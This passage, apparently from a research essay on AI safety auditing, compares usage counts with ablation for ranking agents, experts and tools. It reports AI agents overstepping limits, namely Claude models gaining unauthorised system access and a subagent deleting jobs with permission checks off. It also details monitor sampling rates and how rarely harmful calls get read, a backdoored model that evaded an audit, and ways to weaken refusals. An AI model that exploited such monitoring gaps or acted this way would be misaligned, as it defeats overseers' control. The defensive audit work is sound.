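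The researchers contrast this with using leave-one-out to choose three agents and replacing their models, after which the agents solved 79%. But the two approaches differ in both the ranking and the intervention, so the comparison is weak evidence about the ranking alone. Replacing models keeps all five agents, and the substitute, Qwen3 Coder 30B, is specialized for programming. The fall to 39% is good evidence that removing agents by token count can substantially hurt performance, but showing whether token counts were better than chance would require a comparison with removing three agents at random.

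### A medical team with two outcomes

The same version of the paper includes a fairer test, from an audit of MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team running on GPT-5-mini. One agent assigns the case, specialists discuss it, and a lead physician summarizes the discussion. One reviewer records the reasoning for use in later cases, and another checks the result for safety and ethics. Lu and colleagues measured the team's accuracy on diagnostic exam questions from MedQA and medical ethics questions from MedEthicsQA.

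Removing the three agents that leave-one-out ranked lowest for ethics reduced the ethics score by 4.6%. Choosing the three by token usage instead reduced it by 9.9%, about twice as much. Diagnostic accuracy held up in both cases, but neither set of agents could be removed without lowering the ethics score.

High activity did not indicate a good influence either. Replacing the model of the agent ranked lowest for ethics cut the team's use of GPT-5-mini tokens on the ethics questions by 64.6%, so this agent had probably used most of the team's tokens on those questions. The ethics score rose from 73.3% to 78.9% after the replacement.

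The audit also found that ranking the whole team of agents by their effect on diagnosis gave nearly the reverse of ranking them by their effect on ethics. Keeping the specialists on their original model raised diagnostic accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the ethics score by 6 points. Keeping the safety reviewer on its original model raised the ethics score by 8 points, more than for any other agent, and had almost no effect on diagnosis.

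The reversal is tentative because the ranking for diagnosis depends on tiny differences. On a sample of 100 questions, 1.6 points is fewer than two questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the order of the agents is not very informative on this test. The effects on the ethics score are larger, enough to show that someone who measured only diagnostic accuracy could replace or remove the safety reviewer without noticing any loss.

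### Agents that judge other agents' plans

An agent can also affect the outcome of a task that another agent carries out. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters compete for search and coding tasks. Each model writes a short plan, and all four then score every plan from 0 to 5. A formula combines these scores with the plan's likely cost and a measure of how informative it is, and the model with the best plan carries out the task. The full system also keeps a memory of past auctions, which models cheaper than the provisional winner can use to study winning and losing plans for similar tasks and submit a better plan.

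The obvious way to measure usage is by the share of tasks each model carries out, but this omits its work as a judge and its contributions to the memory. The researchers compared this share with Shapley values, which they calculated by removing a model from all of its roles at once. The table shows each model's percentage of the total for the easiest and hardest coding tasks, with difficulty graded by how long people need to solve them.

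| Coding tasks | Memory | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | No | 23.2 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| Up to 6 seconds | Yes | 26.2 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | No | 0.0 | 9.6 | 24.6 | 65.8 |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | Yes | 9.3 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 30.4 |

In the system without memory, the largest model had the largest Shapley value at every level of difficulty, in both search and coding, although it did not always carry out the most tasks. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that it also contributes by judging plans. However, their task counts appear to come from the system with memory, so the comparison mixes two versions of the system. Within the version with memory, the mismatch is clearest for the smallest model, which carried out about 5% of the coding tasks but received 9% to 26% of the credit, depending on difficulty.

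The researchers attribute this credit to the small model's judging and its contributions to the memory, but its credit on the easy tasks has a simpler explanation. The smallest model working alone solves about 92% as many of the easy coding tasks as the largest, so the four models are nearly interchangeable and each gets about a quarter of the Shapley credit even if their judging is worthless. On the hardest coding tasks, the smallest model's Shapley value was zero without memory, although it was still scoring plans. Its judging apparently added little there, and its 9.3% in the full system must come from the memory. The best evidence that judging matters comes from separate tests in which performance fell when the researchers reduced the number of judges.

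### Which model a group agrees with

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied influence in groups whose members were equally active by design. A typical group had 24 agents, eight running each of three models from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own label, a meaningless five-letter string, and each agent's memory started with 20 copies of its model's label. At every step, a program picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker chose a label, and the listener added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry.

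On average, all three models speak equally often, and no label is better than another. If influence depended only on how often a model speaks, each model's label would win about a third of the time. But the strongest model's label won most often in all seven families tested, and the weakest model's label won least often. In groups of 12 stronger and 12 weaker agents, the stronger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time. In groups that mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is fairly close to chance.

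Their explanation is that stronger models repeat the majority view in their memory more consistently. If a label makes up a share m of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability

x = m · [1 + w(m − s)],

where s is the sum of the squared shares of all the labels and w is a number fitted for each model. Suppose a memory contains two labels in shares of 60% and 40%, so that s = 0.52. An agent with w = 0 says the more common label 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model in the study has w = 2.52 and would say it 72% of the time, while the largest has w = 3.44 and would say it 77% of the time. Small differences of this kind add up over hundreds of exchanges. Minegishi and colleagues estimated w from the same runs that it is meant to explain, however, so its good fit is not an independent test.

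Which agents the group depends on again varies with the outcome. Groups made up of a single model also reach agreement, so removing the strongest model would probably not prevent agreement, but it would change which label the group agrees on. The experiment is also far from ordinary teamwork, because its agents exchange only single labels about a question with no right answer. Agents in a real team can give reasons, and a weaker model with a good argument might persuade a stronger one.

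### Agents at the top of a hierarchy

Activity matches dependence most closely for orchestrators. In the teams that Lu and colleagues studied, the orchestrator writes to every worker in every round, so it would probably rank first by message count, as it does when agents are ranked by the effect of removing them. But replacing the orchestrator's model changed success by at most four percentage points. A high message count is therefore fair evidence that the team needs an orchestrator, but poor evidence that it needs the particular model in that role.

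A senior agent that only approves other agents' work can be used often and still have little effect on the outcome. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated peer review at a machine-learning conference with eight models. An agent acting as area chair read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent, the program chair, received the same documents and the recommendation, and made the final decision. The program chair acted in every case, but its decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944.

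No ablation is needed to work out how much these decisions depended on the program chair. The area chair finishes before the program chair starts, so its recommendation would stand if nobody reviewed it. Removing the program chair would therefore have changed 11 decisions, or 1.2%. In the rest, the program chair may have deferred to the area chair or reached the same conclusion independently, but either way the decision would have been the same without it.

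The program chair had good reason to disagree more often. In these cases, the researchers had written three vague reviews opposing the conference's real decision and one specific review supporting it. The final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time. When the models saw only the paper, they went against the real decision 17 percentage points less often.

Xie and colleagues then added each role's duties to the prompts, telling the program chair to decide independently and to override any recommendation based only on counting votes. With these prompts, decisions followed the vague majority only 28% of the time, but the program chair still disagreed with the area chair in just 48 of 939 cases. That is too few to explain the 20-point drop, so most of the improvement must have come from the area chair's recommendations. The instructions also lowered agreement with the majority from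 99% to 91% in control cases, even though the majority of reviews in those cases were specific and supported the real decision.

Counting how often a senior agent cites each subagent in its final answer can mislead, even though a citation, unlike a message, shows that the subagent's material got through. The senior agent may leave out the part that matters most. In a simulated parliamentary inquiry, Xie and colleagues gave an agent playing a committee chair two witnesses' claims, each with two stated limitations, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, 20% to 65% of the claims the chair cited appeared in its report without either limitation.

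## Refusals and other safety behaviour

Testing only diagnosis would have missed how much the safety reviewer mattered to the simulated medical team. Refusals raise a similar problem inside a single model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, but most people rarely make such requests. A component that refusals depend on can therefore look unimportant in any measurement made on ordinary traffic.

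Suppose that one request in 1,000 calls for a refusal, and that removing an expert makes the model answer all of those requests. The model then behaves differently on only 0.1% of requests. If responses are 200 tokens long and the removal raises the loss by 5 on the first token of each refusal, the average loss rises by only 0.000025 per token. Engmann and colleagues measured an increase about 360 times as large, 0.009, after removing a single expert from OLMoE's first layer. There does not seem to be a published figure for the real share of requests that call for a refusal.

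An expert that refusals depend on may run on many tokens of every kind, so its usage u can be high, unlike that of the tool for restoring deleted files, which the invented office agent seldom called. The expert's conditional effect e is low on ordinary traffic, because it averages a few large effects with many tiny ones. It could be large when averaged over harmful requests alone.

### Which experts harmful prompts use

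One could instead count usage on harmful prompts and look for experts that stand out. In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) compared routing on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in five models. They calculated each expert's share of the selections in its layer.

| Model | Experts | Shared by the two lists of the ten most used |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 4 |
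| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 1,728 | 6 |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 7 |

Two random lists of ten from OLMoE's 1,024 experts would share about 0.1 experts on average, so an overlap of six is very high. The overlap is lowest in Mixtral, probably because Mixtral uses its experts almost evenly, so small differences are enough to reorder the list.

The researchers also compared the full usage distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It ranged from 0.0074 to 0.0408. If a model had only two experts and split harmless prompts evenly between them, a divergence of 0.0074 would correspond to a split of about 60 to 40 on harmful prompts, and 0.0408 to about 73 to 27. The distributions are close overall, but individual experts can still differ noticeably in usage.

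Siddiky and colleagues found that models used a somewhat narrower range of experts for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The share of experts needed to cover 90% of selections was 2 to 7 percentage points smaller for harmful prompts. *MESA*, a project on safety training for these models, also reports more uneven routing on safety data. But Siddiky and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so some of the difference may come from how the prompts were written.

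A measure of each expert's influence was better than usage frequency at identifying the experts that refusals depend on. Siddiky and colleagues did not test the models' general abilities, so it is unclear whether ordinary quality scores would also have changed.

Pruning studies of dense models, which have no separate experts, had already found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small share of the parameters. The best known is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). However, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing 30 components labelled safety-critical from a heavily pruned model left a refusal rate of 32.5%, against 32.6% after random removals. Redundancy could explain the similar rates.

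### Running fewer experts per token

The most detailed evidence on side effects comes from a method engineers use to make models faster. They run fewer experts on each token by dropping those with the lowest routing weights, without deleting any from the model. This uses a measure of usage to decide which experts the model can do without. An earlier study recommended keeping about two thirds of the selected experts, because models then retained 98.8% of their accuracy on average.

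In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested how this setting affects refusals. They gave nine models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside published templates designed to discourage refusal. An automated judge labelled each response as safe or harmful. Because the computation is not exactly reproducible, they also reran seven of the unmodified models four times with the requests in a different order. The share of harmful responses changed by at most 2.75 percentage points between runs.

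At the recommended setting, harmful responses rose significantly in three models under a template that tells the model not to refuse. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with GSM8K as the ordinary quality score.

| Model | Experts kept per token | Harmful responses, all experts | Change with fewer experts | Change in GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 | −2.4 |
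| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 | −1.5 |

The effect was far from universal. Under the same template, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave fewer harmful responses with fewer experts, and Ling-lite and gpt-oss-20b did not change significantly. Two models added later gave more harmful responses only when the researchers removed more experts. On plain requests, the changes in the seven original models ranged from −4.9 to +3.4 points. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen no net change in Qwen1.5-MoE, which had the largest rise under the template.

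Two people also labelled 587 of the responses without knowing which version had produced each one. By their count, the rate of clearly harmful responses rose by 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite it rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.088). The rise for DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 4.7 points when partly harmful responses were included. The evidence that refusal weakened is therefore strong for Qwen1.5-MoE but much less certain for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

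Ordinary quality scores gave almost no warning. In the eight models with accuracy results, scores fell by at most 1.8 points on MMLU and 3.5 points on GSM8K. Qwen1.5-MoE's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which could have looked like an improvement. A loss of accuracy also doesn't always weaken refusal. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE with its weights stored at lower precision lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its rate of harmful responses was 8.5 points lower.

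Another rule keeps the highest-weighted experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold. In Qwen1.5-MoE this raised harmful responses by 30.1 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 7.9, so a quality test would have shown that something was wrong. A third rule drops any expert whose weight is too far below the largest. With a similar number of experts per generated token, it did not significantly raise harmful responses in any of the three models. The number of experts kept therefore does not reliably predict the effect on refusals.

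Part of the effect does not depend on which experts the model loses. In five of the nine models, the routing weights of the running experts do not add up to a fixed total. If the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dropping the last expert lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.7, so the experts contribute less to the layer's output. All five models gave significantly more harmful responses at some level of reduction. The other four models rescale the weights to a fixed total. Of these, only Qwen3 gave significantly more harmful responses, and only when cut to two of its eight experts, where its accuracy also collapsed. In control experiments, the lost weight alone was enough to weaken refusals in all three affected models. Dropping the experts but restoring the total weight weakened refusals only in Qwen1.5-MoE. The weaker refusals in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are therefore not evidence that refusals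 depended on the particular experts dropped.

### The first token

The first few words of a model's response often determine whether it refuses. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE responses that turned harmful when the model used fewer experts, 92 differed from the original response at the first generated token. Potraghloo and colleagues also tried using fewer experts only for the prompt and that first token, letting the unmodified model write the rest. This reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful responses in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. A usage count gives the first token no more weight than any other.

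Their repair, also called SafeStart, uses this concentration by running all the normally selected experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then switching to the reduced number. The researchers also tested it on 889 new requests, after fixing the settings and analysis. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful responses compared with the unmodified model.

| Model | Original requests, with SafeStart | New requests, fewer experts throughout | New requests, with SafeStart |
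|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

The repair sacrifices little speed because most tokens come later. With 8 or 32 requests running at once, SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed from using fewer experts. That gain was 15% to 28% with eight requests but mostly disappears on a busy server. With 128 requests, using fewer experts made generation at most 5% faster in four of the six models timed, so an operator at that load would risk weaker refusals for almost no extra speed.

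SafeStart is less reliable when the decision to refuse comes after the first eight tokens, or when the prompt dictates how the response begins. In one such test on Ling-lite, harmful responses rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points without it. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first token did not account for any of the increase in harmful responses. SafeStart therefore needs testing on each model.

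### Deleting and merging experts

Permanent compression is also risky because the result depends on the calibration text. This is true even of REAP, which can favour rarely used experts. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out that REAP gives a score of zero to any expert that no calibration token reaches, and deletes such experts first. That paper is about a language missing from the calibration text, but REAP could also delete experts that matter for refusals if the text contains no harmful requests. The large overlap in routing makes it less likely that those experts would go entirely unused.

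In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B with different proportions of safety data and found that the effects of compressing experts were highly sensitive to this data. Merging similar experts produced the most unstable behaviour. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, was generally more stable but still changed the models' behaviour.

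In this study, even some of the fairness scores were misleading. Some heavily pruned models appeared less erratic on selected fairness benchmarks, but comparing responses to the same prompts showed that they had moved further from the original model. Similarly, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports that quantization switched up to 21% of individual responses between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same.

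Damage to safety behaviour sometimes comes with a clear drop in general benchmark scores, so an ordinary quality check would reveal the damage. In *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, Hyeon and Do (2026) deleted or merged experts in two models, across 12 settings that kept between half and three quarters of the expert parameters. The average score on 28 benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 39.0%, and accuracy at recognising toxic text fell from 81.2% to 70.8%.

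The warning became less useful once Hyeon and Do tried to repair the models. Briefly retraining all the weights on 1,024 samples of web text raised the average score to 41.8%, but accuracy at recognising toxic text fell slightly further, to 69.3%. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge rose from 43.7% to 47.7%, closer to its original level of 50.8%. Quality scores can improve while some safety measures get worse. None of the measures tested refusal, and Hyeon and Do recommend a separate safety evaluation after compression and retraining.

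In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small dense models. The models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and in calling tools. Refusal declined less, but more than its raw score suggests. The score averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, so a model that answers everything gets 0.5. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62, which is 75% of its original score but only 39% of its original margin above 0.5.

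### Tests that are missing

The largest gap is the lack of published refusal tests on frontier models with fewer or compressed experts. The biggest model that Potraghloo and colleagues tested has 57 billion parameters, and the three with significant increases at the recommended setting have 16 billion or fewer. Developers of pruning methods already work with much larger models. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to a trillion parameters and reported almost no loss on programming tasks, but that result does not measure the effect on refusals.

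Larger models may be less vulnerable. Under the template that tells the model not to refuse, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b originally gave harmful responses to 10.0% and 6.6% of requests, and neither got worse at the recommended setting. Two models are too few to show that strong refusal training gives protection, and both rescale their routing weights, which could explain the result instead. For closed models, only the developers can run the comparison, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a service uses fewer experts than the model used in training.

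Refusal tests are also missing from much of the work on compression. In *RAZOR*, Song and Zheng (2026) deleted a quarter of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's average score on nine tasks rose from 61.6 to 62.1. The tasks cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, long documents, following instructions and tool use, but not refusal. Song and Zheng also compared the pruned model's predictions with the original's on various kinds of text, including safety text. That comparison can detect changes in predictions, but it does not measure how often the pruned model would answer a harmful request.

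## How a safety audit can choose what to monitor

Auditors have to choose what to examine, because nobody can read every transcript that a large AI system produces or test every expert inside it. Published guidance mostly starts from risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify AI developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. These audits would cover the whole organisation, including the AI systems its own staff use, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers controls on the model, the system around it and the company's governance.

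No guidance or company report from 2025 or 2026 seems to tell auditors to watch the most-used components first. But sampling traffic at random has nearly the same effect, because rarely used components contribute few calls to the sample.

### How one developer samples its traffic

Anthropic uses AI models called monitors to read transcripts of other AI models working inside the company. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two monitors. One reads the reasoning an agent writes before answering. It covers all reasoning from the most common scaffolds (the programs that run an agent's tool calls) and 5% of other reasoning that shows signs of tool use. The other monitor also reads the prompts, at the rates in this table.

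| Traffic | Share the monitor reads | Harmful calls needed for a 95% chance of reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that take an action, from the most common scaffolds | 25% | 11 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

The last column is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), where f is the share of calls the monitor reads. This formula assumes that the monitor samples calls independently and recognises every harmful call it reads. These figures understate actual coverage, because the second monitor also reads everything the first one flags.

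The rates depend partly on usage, since the most common scaffolds get the most scrutiny, and partly on what a call can do. An action in a common scaffold is 125 times as likely to enter the second monitor's sample as a tool call in an unusual one. In a run of ten calls, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one call if it samples at the higher rate, and a 2% chance at the lower rate.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's August 2026 description of this monitoring, in which the company gives the same rates and adds that it excludes some non-coding use. thezvi objects to exempting any category, however harmless it looks, and suggests giving every output a small chance of being read by a monitor.

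Anthropic chooses which features to monitor inside a model by the concepts they are linked to. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers have associated with a concept. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that searched for features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task). The system then checked samples of training transcripts for those features.

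In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a third party's test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after an evaluation. thezvi puts the number of evaluation runs involved at 141,006. If each incident was a single run, a reviewer who read a random 10% of the runs would have had a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three, and would have had to read about 63% for a 95% chance. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal work by agents.

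In an earlier test, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, then ran its usual alignment audit on the model. The audit missed the behaviour, although the company's monitors detected it in the model's transcripts. Anthropic concluded that its audits may miss behaviour that occurs rarely, or never, in the usage they sample.

### The sampling arithmetic

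If a share r of calls is harmful, a random sample of n calls includes at least one harmful call with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, that probability reaches 95% when n is about 3/r.

Suppose one tool receives 0.1% of an agent's calls and 1% of those calls are harmful. Harmful calls to this tool are then one in 100,000 of all calls, so an auditor who samples uniformly from all calls has to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor who samples only calls to this tool has to read about 300. That is 1,000 times fewer, and the factor is one divided by the tool's share of calls, whatever share of its calls is harmful.

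These numbers hold only if whoever reads the calls recognises every harmful one. With a monitor that catches 70% of harmful calls, the audit would need about 430 calls from the tool instead of 300. Harmful calls must also be independent of one another. If they cluster in a few runs, 300 calls from ten runs provide much less evidence than 300 calls from 300 runs.

### Absence, misbehaviour and exposure

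An auditor can ask what fails if a component is absent, what harm follows if it misbehaves, and how often it is used in situations where it could go wrong. Ablation helps answer only the first question, because it measures what happens when the component is removed.

A hypothetical office agent can send e-mail, though it could instead leave its drafts for a person to send. Removing the e-mail tool would add a few minutes to that person's day, but a single message with the wrong attachment could expose a customer's medical records. With a filter that blocks dangerous commands, removal is the larger risk. If the filter blocks too much, it slows people down, but without it, an agent could destroy a database.

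*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much the effects of a component's absence can differ from those of its misbehaviour. In the experiments, one agent read the opinions of five peers before answering questions. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of tools, and each had one right answer. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several smaller ones.

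With five honest peers, accuracy was generally the same as with none, or slightly higher, so an ablation that removed all five would suggest that the deciding agent hardly needs them. But accuracy fell sharply when three of the five argued for a wrong answer, and when all five did, Gemma 3 12B answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly.

Most of the models withstood one or two dishonest peers. Corrupting agents one at a time can therefore miss a vulnerability, just as removing backup heads one at a time misses their combined effect. The models in this experiment are old, and agents in working systems can often check a claim instead of only reading opinions about it. Ko and colleagues found, though, that a reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

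Ko and colleagues also varied the length of a single dishonest peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, and longer arguments lowered accuracy more. In this case, an agent's token count partly indicates how much harm it could do. More capable dishonest peers also did more harm, but a token count would not show a peer's capability.

Usage counts are most informative about exposure to attack, but some calls are riskier than others. A tool that reads a company's own database a million times may never process text written by an attacker, while one that opens web pages 1,000 times may do so often. Counting only calls that involve outside text would measure exposure better than counting all calls.

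### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers who work on nuclear plants have long had to decide which equipment deserves the most attention. Their methods rest on a model of how the failures of individual parts combine into an accident. Let Q be the probability that the whole system fails, Q(i failed) that probability if component i has certainly failed, and Q(i works) that probability if component i certainly works. Three common measures are:

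- Birnbaum importance = Q(i failed) − Q(i works)
- Fussell–Vesely importance = [Q − Q(i works)] / Q
- Risk achievement worth = Q(i failed) / Q

Birnbaum importance is the difference between the risk when the component has failed and the risk when it works. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that would disappear if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component were not working.

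A hypothetical system fails if component A fails, or if components B and C both fail. A fails with probability 0.001, and B and C each fail with probability 0.1, all independently. The system fails with probability about 0.011.

| Component | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.09 | 91 |
| B or C | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9.2 |

A has by far the highest risk achievement worth, because nothing can replace it. But A is so reliable that it causes little of the present risk, and its Fussell–Vesely importance is a tenth of B's. An engineer would start with B and C when deciding what to improve, but with A when deciding what must never go out of service.

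The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows plant operators to use these measures when they classify equipment. Under industry guidance that the Commission has endorsed, a component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. For events that disable several similar components at once, the risk achievement worth threshold is 20. A panel of plant experts then reviews the classification, since no risk model includes everything. An emergency generator that runs only for tests can easily qualify, because the criteria don't include hours of operation.

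Leave-one-out corresponds to the special case of Birnbaum importance in which every other component certainly works, so B and C would both score zero. Birnbaum importance otherwise scores them above zero because it includes the chance that the other one has failed. If all components share one failure probability, averaging Birnbaum importance over every value of that probability from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

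Nuclear risk models also separate absence from misbehaviour. A valve may fail to open when needed, or it may open when it should stay shut, and engineers give each failure its own probability and consequences. This distinction would transfer well to tools and subagents, but the probabilities would not, because nobody has failure statistics for an expert or a subagent comparable to those for pumps and valves, and AI components often fail together on the same unusual input. Risk achievement worth is easier to apply to AI systems than Fussell–Vesely importance because an auditor can set the component to "failed" without knowing how likely that is. The auditor still needs a baseline Q, such as the measured failure rate of the intact system.

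### Operational profiles and the case for usage

Software engineers have a well-developed argument for testing what people use most. John Musa set it out in a 1993 article, *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. An operational profile is a list of the operations a program performs, with the share pₖ of use that each one accounts for. A tester with time for N tests gives operation k about N·pₖ of them. If operation k fails with probability fₖ, users meet failures at the rate

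F = Σ pₖfₖ.

Tests that follow the profile estimate F directly, and they tend to reveal first the faults that users would meet most often.

Musa made an exception for rare operations whose failure would be very serious, such as shutting down a nuclear plant in trouble. Testers can give these operations a separate profile, so that their tests are allocated separately from those for ordinary operations. Testers can also weight each operation by its criticality cₖ, which gives it N·pₖcₖ / Σ pⱼcⱼ tests. If an operation makes up 0.1% of use but its failure would be 1,000 times as serious as any other, it gets about half of the tests. Testers can still estimate F by multiplying each operation's observed failure rate by its true share of use and summing the results.

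Usage counts are useful in an AI audit because they are very easy to collect and roughly measure exposure. If component k receives a share pₖ of N calls, a fraction rₖ of those calls is harmful, and each harmful call does damage hₖ, the total damage from component k is N·pₖ·rₖ·hₖ. When rₖ and hₖ are similar across components, the most-used component does the most damage.

Frequent use also yields enough data to estimate how often a component causes harm. If none of 100,000 calls to a tool was harmful, an auditor can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 0.003%. If none of 20 calls was harmful, that limit rises to 14%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a rarely used component is safe.

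Even heavily used parts of a system can escape attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate Anthropic's models. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Checking the busiest channels first would probably have exposed this gap within the eleven months it lasted.

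Fixing a component prevents damage of N·pₖ·rₖ·hₖ, so usage counts in full when an auditor decides what to fix. When the auditor decides what to read next, reading one more call to that component reveals expected damage of rₖ·hₖ, which does not depend on usage. An auditor looking for unknown problems should therefore read calls to the components where a single call is most likely to be harmful, or where nobody knows how likely harm is.

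### A procedure for choosing

No published procedure seems to combine these methods. The procedure below is an inference from the evidence on attention, experts, tools and subagents, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The auditor begins by listing every component, including those with zero usage. For a model, that includes experts that no token in the sample text reached. For an agent, it includes tools nobody has seen it call, filters that should be running and subagents that other subagents can start. The list has to come from the system's code and configuration, because logs can be incomplete. In a case described on rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a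 large number of jobs. Staff learned about the unmonitored subagents, whose usage in the monitoring records would have been zero, only because of the deletion.

Signals that are easy to collect can then shorten the list. For experts, one pass over sample text gives the routing counts and each expert's largest output, which identifies possible super experts. A gradient measurement is worth adding because Siddiky and colleagues found that usage is a poor guide to which experts refusals depend on. For tools and subagents, the most useful of these signals is probably what each one is allowed to do, such as delete files, spend money or start other agents. The auditor should keep a component if any one signal stands out, as the nuclear guidance does, because averaging the signals would let a low usage count offset a dangerous permission. Including a few components chosen at random from the rest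 would help check the screening.

The auditor next ablates each component on the shortlist alone, then ablates groups that might compensate for one another, such as agents with the same tools. If a main component is already known, removing it first can reveal its backups. The auditor also needs to test tools and subagents that are present but wrong, for example by making a tool return false results or having one, two or three subagents at a time argue for a harmful plan. Experts have no equally natural way to fail. The auditor can amplify or reverse an expert's output, but this may put the model in a state it never reaches in use.

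An audit should measure safety outcomes as well as quality. For a model, that means testing refusals with full-length answers under prompts that discourage refusing, and reporting the worst few percent of cases alongside the average. For agents, it means counting harmful actions as well as completed tasks. Components need a separate ranking for each outcome, as they did in the medical team that Lu and colleagues audited.

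To monitor ordinary use, the auditor divides calls into predefined groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The simplest strata are the components. Sampling 300 calls from each of 50 tools gives 15,000 calls in total. If 1% of a tool's calls are harmful, this sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A uniform sample of the same size would have only a 14% chance if that tool received 0.1% of the traffic. If a tool has had fewer than 300 calls, the auditor can read all of them and stage more cases.

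Stratified sampling only helps with differences that someone thought to record. The model that Anthropic trained to behave badly after several sessions with one memory file might look normal in a sample stratified by tool. A small uniform sample of all traffic, of the kind thezvi recommends, would also help because it does not depend on the auditor's categories. Sampling whole runs as well as single calls would help detect behaviour that shows only over many steps.

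Changing the system can make the results out of date. Retraining can alter whether a model needs its super experts, and a different prompt can change which experts it uses. Anthropic notes that a new tool or scaffold could bring out harmful behaviour that had never appeared in its internal use. Repeating the whole audit after every small edit would be excessive, but the list, the signals that take little compute and a fixed set of safety tests could run automatically each time. A clear change in any of them would be a reason to repeat the ablations.

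### What it would cost

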